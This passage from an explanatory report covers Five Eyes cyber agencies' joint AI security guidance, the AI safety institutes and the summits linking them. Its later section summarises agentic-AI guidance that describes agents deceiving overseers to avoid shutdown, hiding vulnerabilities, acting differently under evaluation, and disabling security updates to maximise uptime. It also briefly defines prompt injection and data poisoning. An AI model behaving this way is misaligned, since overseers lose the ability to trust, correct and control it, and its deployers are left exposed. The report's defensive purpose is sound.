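# Five Eyes AI security guidance, the AI safety institutes and wider international cooperation

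## The cyber agencies, the AI safety institutes and what each produces

Two kinds of government body do much of the international work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. National cyber security agencies publish advice on how to build and run AI systems so that attackers cannot steal or subvert them. The agencies of five English-speaking countries, the Five Eyes, write much of this advice, often with partners elsewhere. AI safety institutes test the most capable AI models and study the harm those models could do. Britain and the United States founded the first two. Neither kind of body regulates AI companies, and both rely mostly on persuasion and cooperation.

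### The Five Eyes and their cyber agencies

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of British and American code-breaking in the Second World War. In March 1946 the two countries' signals intelligence boards signed the secret UKUSA Agreement to share intercepted foreign traffic, acquired documents, and decrypted and translated messages. The other three countries joined later. The British and American services released papers dating from 1940 to 1956 only in June 2010, as announced in NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). How the alliance works today remains largely secret, though The National Interest's *After 75 Years, the Five Eyes Intelligence Alliance Remains a Mystery* quotes a joint statement in which the two services say it governs how they share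 "communication, translation, analysis, and code-breaking information".

Six cyber agencies write the Five Eyes' joint advice on AI. Five of them either belong to a signals intelligence service or are one, which links the advice to the alliance's work of intercepting messages. The two jobs are different, and nothing in the 1946 terms of exchange calls for advising the public on software security.

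| Cyber agency | Country | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) | Australia | Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence service |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) | Canada | Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence service |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the signals intelligence service |
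| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) | United Kingdom | GCHQ, the signals intelligence service |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | United States | Department of Homeland Security |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | United States | Department of Defense; the NSA is itself the signals intelligence service |

Unlike the other five agencies, CISA is a civilian agency whose job is to protect domestic networks and infrastructure. The other five had long trusted one another with sensitive material before any of them wrote about AI, which probably explains why they find it easy to publish together. They also issue joint statements at short notice. On 22 June 2026, officials of all five countries warned that the newest AI models were about to make hackers considerably more capable, as Reuters reported in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose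 urgent cyber* (2026). New Zealand's NCSC published the warning as *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

### Joint guidance

Joint guidance is security advice published together by the cyber agencies of several countries. Two of these documents matter most for AI. On 27 November 2023, NCSC-UK and CISA led the publication of NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (the 2023 Guidelines), which cover all types of machine learning systems, from design to daily operation. On 1 May 2026, the six Five Eyes agencies published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the agentic guidance). It covers AI agents, which are systems in which a language model plans and takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, without continuous human intervention.

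One or two agencies usually lead each publication. NCSC-UK and CISA lead the 2023 Guidelines, with 21 other bodies listed as partners. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which are among the companies with the most at stake in the advice. The six agencies behind the agentic guidance describe themselves as co-authors, and the Australian government holds the copyright. *Choosing Secure and Verifiable Technologies*, a guide for technology buyers, gives more detailed credits: ASD's ACSC produced it in partnership with CISA, while agencies from Canada, Britain, New Zealand and South Korea "further contributed".

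An agency can also join a publication that another agency leads by adding its name and seal to the document, which officials call co-sealing. When CISA and its partners updated their guide to secure software in October 2023, eight more foreign agencies co-sealed it.

The seal commits an agency to very little that anyone could enforce. The agency tells its own public that it stands behind the content, and it would look foolish if it published contrary advice a month later. Neither the 2023 Guidelines nor the agentic guidance obliges a participating agency to seek a new law, inspect a company or report on progress. The seal also does not show how much work an agency did, since a partner that rewrote half a chapter and one that only approved the final draft can look the same on the cover.

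The organisations that receive the advice are also free to disregard it. The agencies "recommend" and "urge", and they name no inspector and no penalty. They provide the 2023 Guidelines "as is" and refuse liability for loss, injury or damage from using them, except where the law requires otherwise. According to the notice at the end of the agentic guidance, the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice, and readers should get independent professional advice on anything important. The Australian government and the co-authoring agencies accept "no responsibility or liability" for losses that come from relying on it. A statute could hardly carry such a notice, because a government that imposes a duty cannot also tell people that they follow it at their own risk.

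Advice can still become binding through a contract. ASD's ACSC and CISA wrote *Choosing Secure and Verifiable Technologies* partly for organisations that buy digital products. If a hospital or a ministry copies a recommendation into a purchase contract, the supplier is bound by it, although the agencies do not enforce it.

### Secure by design

Much of this advice rests on secure by design, the principle that manufacturers should build security into a product from the start and take responsibility for their customers' security, so that customers do not have to add protection afterwards. The cyber agencies of seven countries (the Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands) set out the principle in an April 2023 guide, which urged manufacturers to ship only products that meet it. Computer Weekly's *UK joins key allies to launch secure-by-design guidelines* describes the guide as help for manufacturers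 in keeping customers safe. The October 2023 update explained in more detail what meeting the principle involves.

The case for applying it to AI starts from the supply chain. A company that sells an AI product may have built it on another firm's model, with data from a third firm and a cloud service from a fourth. The customer at the end cannot see into most of this and usually lacks the expertise to judge it. The NCSC and its partners conclude that the providers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the chain, because they are the ones able to do something about it. In practice they ask a provider to:

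- make the safest setting the default or, ideally, the only option;
- give customers good audit logs at no extra charge;
- tell users plainly which risks they are accepting where the provider cannot remove them, and how to use the component securely.

They also want company leaders to treat all this as a top business priority, which is harder to check than a default setting.

The agentic guidance applies the principle to agents. It treats AI systems as fundamentally ordinary IT systems and calls for organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks. One of its examples of bad design is a calendar bot with access to everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked. An attacker who takes over that bot gains access to everybody's meetings, and the individual user could not have prevented this by being careful.

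Cost is the weak point of the agencies' secure by design approach. They admit in the 2023 Guidelines that it takes significant resources throughout a system's life, and that security often comes second when development moves fast. They argue that early spending avoids expensive redesign later. That may be true over the life of a product, but voluntary advice does not remove a company's incentive to delay the spending when it is racing a competitor to release.

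### The AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model or system can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might give a model increasingly difficult hacking problems and record how many it solves, or use prompts to try to get around its safeguards.

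The British institute, UK AISI, grew out of a government taskforce on AI models that had operated since April 2023. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed body of its kind. Until July 2026 it belonged to the science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up that ministry, and under Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but who supervises it may still be unclear. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found AI policy spread across several departments and could not tell how much of it the minister for AI would oversee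 day to day.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the center's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISI and the two American cyber agencies answer to three different departments: Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense.

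UK AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers for access before release, and they consider that access under threat. They still judge the institute highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities its pre-release tests have found and the non-profits that have adopted its testing tools.

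The institutes produce research and testing methods rather than guidelines. In one recent study, the AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of leading AI models and compared "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in the journal *Science*. The American institute planned similar work. In a November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Commerce Department said that the institute and its partner agencies would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard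 sets of scored tasks) and carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Little of the American work now reaches the public, so outsiders can read UK AISI's findings much more easily than CAISI's. An Associated Press story of November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes CAISI as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. According to AP reporting in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

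The cyber agencies and the institutes both write about testing, which can hide the difference between them. In the 2023 Guidelines, the cyber agencies tell providers to release a model only after benchmarking and red teaming. An institute runs such tests itself and reports what a named model did. The cyber agencies' recommendation applies to any model and goes out of date slowly. The agentic guidance of May 2026 still listed the 2023 Guidelines as further reading. A test result is far more specific, but a new model can make it outdated within months, and it gives a hospital no instructions for setting up its software.

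The British government treats the two roles as separate. In a written statement to the UK Parliament in February 2025, ministers described NCSC-UK as the national technical authority for cyber security, including for AI, and said the institute would build on NCSC-UK's expertise. In October 2026 both bodies put their names to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which describes them working together on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents while the institute evaluates the latest models.

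### November 2023

The British and American AI safety institutes and the first large joint guideline on AI appeared within four weeks of each other. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said on 26 October 2023 that Britain would set up an AI safety institute, and he launched it on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In London on 1 November, during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute. The 2023 Guidelines followed on 27 November, backed by 23 agencies from 18 countries.

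The timing suggests a common worry more than a common plan. British work on testing models and the agencies' work on secure by design both go back to April 2023, well before the Bletchley summit. The 2023 Guidelines do not mention the summit or either institute, and neither institute is listed as a contributor, which is unsurprising because both were less than a month old. A note refers to the duties that President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave to NIST, the American institute's parent. The agencies also call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems. If they are right, the institutes depend on the agencies' work, and agencies that advise on AI have good reason to want the institutes' results. Whether governments have organised themselves accordingly depends on which countries sign the guidance and which have joined the institutes' work, how the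 agencies and the institutes divide the subject between them, and how test findings reach the people who write the advice.

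## The summits, the Network and the countries that sign the guidance

NCSC-UK presented the 2023 Guidelines as a follow-up to the Bletchley summit, although the Guidelines do not mention the summit. The agency said in its press notice, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, that they "build on AI Safety Summit to establish global collaboration on AI". On the same day, Claire W wrote in a post on the agency's blog, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, that the summit had stressed a secure by design approach, the key principle behind the Guidelines.

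CISA, the other lead agency, did not mention the summit in its announcement and described the Guidelines as a complement to the voluntary safety commitments of American AI companies. The link to Bletchley is therefore a British account, and it may give the summit too much credit. Lindy Cameron, then head of NCSC-UK, had already warned in June 2023 against adding security to AI systems as an afterthought, and the first secure by design guide was older still. The summit probably helped with publicity and finding partners.

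### Bletchley, the G7 and the first 18 countries

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed, mentions cyber security once, where the governments say they are "especially concerned" by the risks of the most capable models in fields such as cyber security and biotechnology. They worry mainly about what such a model could do to other people's networks, whereas the 2023 Guidelines deal with attacks on the AI system itself. The declaration also concentrates on the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which the Guidelines do not single out. The phrase "secure by design" does not appear in the declaration, so if the summit stressed the principle, it did so elsewhere.

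The declaration did more for the institutes. In it, governments resolved to develop safety testing tools and to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. A year later, the institutes founded their own network.

NCSC-UK also called the Guidelines complementary to the G7 Hiroshima Process. The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began that process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and used it to write a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers developers' conduct in general, while the Guidelines cover only cyber security, in more depth. All seven countries signed the Guidelines. Governments still backed the code in May 2024, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government.

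NCSC-UK's press notice names 22 of the 23 signatories, omitting Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which appears in the blog post. Several signatories are not conventional cyber agencies, including South Korea's National Intelligence Service, Nigeria's agency for developing information technology, and Japan's second signatory, the science and technology policy secretariat of its Cabinet Office. The American signatories included the FBI as well as CISA and the NSA.

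### Seoul, San Francisco and the Network

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. China again took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). A smaller group agreed a separate text about the institutes, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The group consisted of the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

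They said they might share information about models' capabilities, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. They expressed only a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes, which the UK government's press release described as a commitment to launch one. The statement mentions security only once, in a phrase about "appropriate research security practices", and assigns no task to the cyber agencies.

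The promise closest to the cyber agencies' subject came from companies. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leading developers made voluntary commitments, including one to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for their unreleased model weights (quoted from AGORA's copy). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the model's safety depends in part on ordinary computer security. The clause sets no standard of protection, and a company could satisfy its wording with a modest budget.

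Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. They also agreed to publish protocols for handling severe risks. Twelve companies had published one when METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the protocols in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The protocols' measures included information security.

The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Commission represented the EU. Kenya had not been part of the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had both agreed to it but did not join the Network under their own names.

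The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members used "guidance" more narrowly than the cyber agencies do, to mean shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret tests of advanced models. They also planned to run joint testing exercises and to share results from national evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each institute withhold results.

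The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the membership stayed the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In it, ministers and officials speak mostly of trust and of measurement that businesses can rely on.

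This was still the case in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul alongside another research conference, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then the members had completed their first best practice document, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. They intend to agree further practices, particularly for agents. The cyber agencies had published their own advice on agents two months earlier.

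### Paris and New Delhi

France used its summit in February 2025 to bring the two communities together. Its national cyber agency, ANSSI, published a joint risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which explicitly builds on the 2023 Guidelines. Nineteen foreign agencies from 18 countries co-signed it, including two from the Netherlands. Five other French public bodies signed, including the data protection authority and the national metrology laboratory. Britain and Canada were the only Five Eyes countries to sign.

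In one recommendation to governments, the signatories say policy-makers should foster dialogue "between cybersecurity agencies and AI Safety Institutes (or similar)", while clearly defining who is responsible for what. They want the two sides to share information on emerging threats and align their efforts to protect critical systems. The signatories probably thought the existing dialogue was not good enough, since they recommended fostering it. Two of them, NCSC-UK and Canada's Cyber Centre, come from countries that had their own institutes.

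ANSSI tried the idea out during the summit, on 11 February, when almost 250 cyber and AI specialists worked through a simulated attack on an AI system and its suppliers, according to its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). The heads of partner cyber agencies also met in Paris to review their work on securing AI. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, concluded that cyber and AI experts needed to work together better.

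None of the joint publications in the table below dates from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. India's computer emergency response team had signed the French analysis the year before, and no other publication in the table has an Indian signature.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to take AI safety to the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), governments would agree on four guardrails:

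- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The announcement gives NCSC-UK no part in that work, though it covers cyber security at length. Burnham cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had enabled. The government had also put £500 million into a single package for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

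Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His government still intends to seek the agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

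The United States may be the hardest member to persuade. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A set of principles doesn't need a new body, but somebody has to carry out the independent checks. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, described the plan on 4 December as caught between American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, with very little time.

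### Who signs the joint publications

The cyber agencies have no fixed membership for their advice on AI, and the group changes from one publication to the next.

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian-led guide for organisations that use AI, followed the 2023 Guidelines within two months. Besides the Australian lead, CISA (2024) lists 14 agencies from ten countries, including Sweden, a newcomer. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives the same total. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which is not an AI safety institute, then led advice on running AI systems built by others. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) names only Five Eyes partners for this advice.

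Canada is missing from the NSA's next publication, *AI Data Security* (2025), and from the co-sealing agencies listed in the NSA's announcement. Germany and the Netherlands joined the Five Eyes for CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers that control physical processes such as power generation. ASD's ACSC says it co-authored that guide with CISA. The six Five Eyes cyber agencies issued the two 2026 publications on their own. Australia led the agentic guidance, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. The heads of all six agencies signed the June call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

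| Publication | Date | Lead | Countries of all signatories, including the lead | Agencies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 Guidelines | 27 November 2023 | NCSC-UK and CISA | Five Eyes, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea | 23 | 18 |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | January 2024 | ASD's ACSC | Five Eyes, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | 15 | 11 |
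| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 15 April 2024 | NSA | Five Eyes | 7 | 5 |
| *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | February 2025 | ANSSI (France) | France, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, United Kingdom | 20, plus five other French bodies | 19 |
| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | NSA | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 6 | 4 |
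| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | 3 December 2025 | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | 9 | 7 |
| The agentic guidance | 1 May 2026 | ASD's ACSC | Five Eyes | 6 | 5 |
| *The AI shift in cyber risk* (call to action) | 22 June 2026 | None named | Five Eyes | 6 | 5 |

The number of countries signing the guidance led by Five Eyes agencies has fallen from 18 in 2023 to five. Japan, Singapore, Norway and Israel have not signed any of it since January 2024. Fewer American agencies sign it too. The FBI signed every Five Eyes-led publication up to December 2025 but neither of the two from 2026.

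The fall in the number of countries looks less dramatic because the seven behind the operational technology guide also issued the first secure by design guide in April 2023. The broad coalition of November 2023 may have been the exception. Other countries also remained interested. The French analysis had one more country behind it than the 2023 Guidelines, and ten countries signed both.

The agencies do not appear to have explained the change, or Canada's absence in May 2025. One guess is that they wanted to publish faster. In June 2026 the six agency heads warned that assumptions about cyber risk could now become outdated within months, and six agencies that work together every week can clear a text faster than 23. Another guess is that the narrower subjects of the later documents attracted fewer partners.

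In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation" of American models, which means training one model on another's answers. The United States published it without even its closest allies.

### How the memberships compare

Eight of the 18 countries that signed the 2023 Guidelines are members of the Network in their own right: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another five, Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Italy and Poland, take part only through the EU. Chile, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria and Norway are not in the Network. Kenya and the EU are members but did not sign the Guidelines.

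New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside the Network, although its cyber agency has signed every Five Eyes-led publication in the table. It joined the Bletchley Declaration only in October 2024. Anything its agency learns from the institutes' unpublished work presumably has to come through an ally.

The Bletchley group is much wider. Thirteen of its 28 countries signed the 2023 Guidelines a few weeks after the summit. The 15 that did not sign included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. India, Ireland and the Netherlands later signed the French analysis. China has signed none of the eight publications and does not belong to the Network.

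A summit can include China, which any credible agreement on the most capable models will eventually have to do. But the resulting text is vague, because governments with very different interests have to accept every sentence. The 28 governments at Bletchley could agree that cyber risks were serious, but not on how to defend a network, because some of them regard others as the likely attackers. The G20 would face the same difficulty with the Manchester Compact, made harder by Russia's membership.

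The Network is small enough for its members to run tests together and argue about methods, and Kenya and Singapore are members, which gives it some reach beyond the G7. It cannot make a government adopt a method or a company submit a model. Openness is also difficult, because sensitive material such as cyber datasets could help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, with an exception for such material.

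The Five Eyes have the advantage with sensitive material, because they can write from intelligence that they could never show to 18 countries. In June 2026 the six agency heads called their partnership "deep and transparent" and described their sharing of threat information as critical to collective security. But a company in Tokyo or Milan may take the agentic guidance less seriously because its own government did not sign it. The 2023 Guidelines had government backing in 18 countries, though such a large group would struggle to revise a text every few months.

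Overlap between the countries that sign the guidance and those in the Network is weak evidence of contact between the agencies and the institutes, because a government usually has different people working on each. NCSC-UK signs the guidance for Britain, and UK AISI coordinates the Network. No AI safety institute is named as a signatory of any publication in the table.

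## What the guidance covers and what the institutes test

The 2023 Guidelines from NCSC and its partner cyber agencies tell providers to release an AI system only after a security evaluation. They say providers should also run other tests, "such as safety or fairness", but treat these as out of scope and leave it to others to explain how to run them.

The exclusion fits their view that cyber security is a precondition of AI safety. If an attacker can corrupt a model's training data or slip new instructions into the model, last week's safety test is weak evidence of how it will behave today. But security is not enough by itself, because a company can protect its model perfectly against thieves and still sell a product that helps a customer make a poison.

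### The four stages of the 2023 Guidelines

The agencies arrange their advice by the stages of an AI system's life. One demand from each gives an idea of the level of detail:

- **Design:** if an AI component can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider restricts which actions it can take.
- **Development:** the provider keeps an alternative ready for critical systems in case a component does not meet its security criteria.
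- **Deployment:** as soon as training ends, the provider computes and shares a cryptographic hash of the model files. This is a kind of digital fingerprint, with which customers can check that nobody has altered the model.
- **Operation:** the provider treats a major update like a new version, because a change to the data, model or prompts can change how the system behaves.

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary software, except for the attacks on the machine-learning components. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries.

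The agencies did not keep strictly to the scope they had set. They tell providers to prevent malicious use of their systems, and to protect any assessments of a model's "potentially unsafe capabilities", since these could help an attacker. Their reading list includes an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, so they knew about the wider dangers but chose not to advise on how to test for them.

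### Attacks on a system and harm from a model

If a hospital used a chatbot, a cyber agency would worry that a hacker could use it to read patients' records, while an institute would test whether the model behind it could help somebody grow a dangerous pathogen, regardless of which hospital was using it.

Britain made much the same distinction in its voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The science ministry, which then housed UK AISI, commissioned a security architect to explain how to follow the code's thirteen principles, and NCSC-UK officials reviewed each version. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos puts the misuse of AI models out of scope but argues that security underpins all of AI safety. For instance, human oversight and limits on how fast a user can send requests hinder both thieves and customers with bad intentions.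 The government offered the code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

The American institute, CAISI, has recently worked mostly on testing the risks from AI models rather than on securing the models themselves. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Scale developed it with CAISI to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

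A month later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with, say, an internet search. About two weeks before the draft, ABC News carried a report that the center had stopped publishing its research, but it evidently still publishes methods.

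Hacking concerns both the AI safety institutes and the cyber agencies. The ability to break into networks is the kind of dangerous capability the institutes measure in models, and the agencies have to defend against anyone who uses a model that has it.

### Misbehaving models in the agentic guidance

The 2023 boundary is much less clear in the guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

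| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's wide access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on old permission checks, which an attacker exploits to reach customer accounts |
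| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways that nobody intended | An agent installing updates also deletes firewall logs, because a malicious insider slipped that into the request |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a false output and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an action | Several agents approve a wrong payment between them, and their scattered logs do not show which one erred |

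Four of the five are recognisably about computer security, though the structural and accountability failures can happen without an attacker. Under the fifth, behaviour, the agencies cover problems that have been studied for years in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. A standard problem in that field is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose.

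The agencies also warn about deception. An agent may misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or hide a vulnerability it should have reported. It may also behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation, which makes a good test result less reassuring. The agencies state that some AI systems have already shown a capacity for strategic deception, but give no source.

The guidance treats deception by a model as a security problem. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to expect unexpected behaviour, and to limit the damage that behaviour can do. It does not try to explain why a model deceives or how to stop it from deceiving. This approach is sensible because a dishonest agent and one that an attacker controls can do similar things with the same access, and an organisation can restrict that access without knowing which it has.

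The agencies recommend treating safety and security together using System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system, including parts that work correctly on their own. "Safety" here means preventing accidents in a complex system, which differs somewhat from what an institute tests when it checks whether a model helps with biological weapons. The recommendation is still a clear change from 2023, when the agencies left safety tests out. The change is probably a response to AI agents, since a system that can delete files may do serious damage without any attacker.

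### The institutes move towards security

The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

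It is hard to tell from the announcement how much Kyle wanted to change. It described a new focus, but Kyle said in it that the institute's work would stay the same, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better described what the team had always done.

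Kyle also warned there that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. "Security" in the institute's name therefore covers more than protection from attackers, so the institute could keep studying deceptive models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence. Khlaaf argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the government's institute would investigate this, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear systems before they were ready. In Khlaaf's view, evaluation has to be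 independent and insulated from partnerships with industry.

The government had made itself easier to criticise by announcing an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. A different government unit had negotiated it, but Anthropic also works with the institute on evaluations. Kyle does not mention AI Now in his written statement. He argues that companies' cooperation lets the government run informed tests, and he promises to test models wherever they come from. That is a fair answer on access, but it does not address Khlaaf's worry about independence.

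The American government gave quite different reasons for converting the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change on 3 June 2025, called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Although the center's name does not mention security, as the British institute's does, Lutnick wanted it to look for vulnerabilities and threats in both American and foreign systems. NIST (2025) described its research with industry as "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

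Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the old institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Both may be right, since the center stayed in NIST and kept testing models, but its political leadership became much less willing to describe the work as a restraint on companies.

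The center's name changed again in 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to safety or security. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a campaign that went so far that the Homeland Security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI" during a nationwide halt to air traffic.

### An agent told to maximise uptime

An example in the agentic guidance illustrates how the work divides in practice. An organisation tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible. Security updates require restarts, which count as downtime, so the agent disables the updates. By following its instructions, the agent has left the system unprotected against newly discovered flaws before any attacker has acted.

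The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not work through the remedy for this case, but several of their general recommendations apply to it. The organisation that deploys the agent should:

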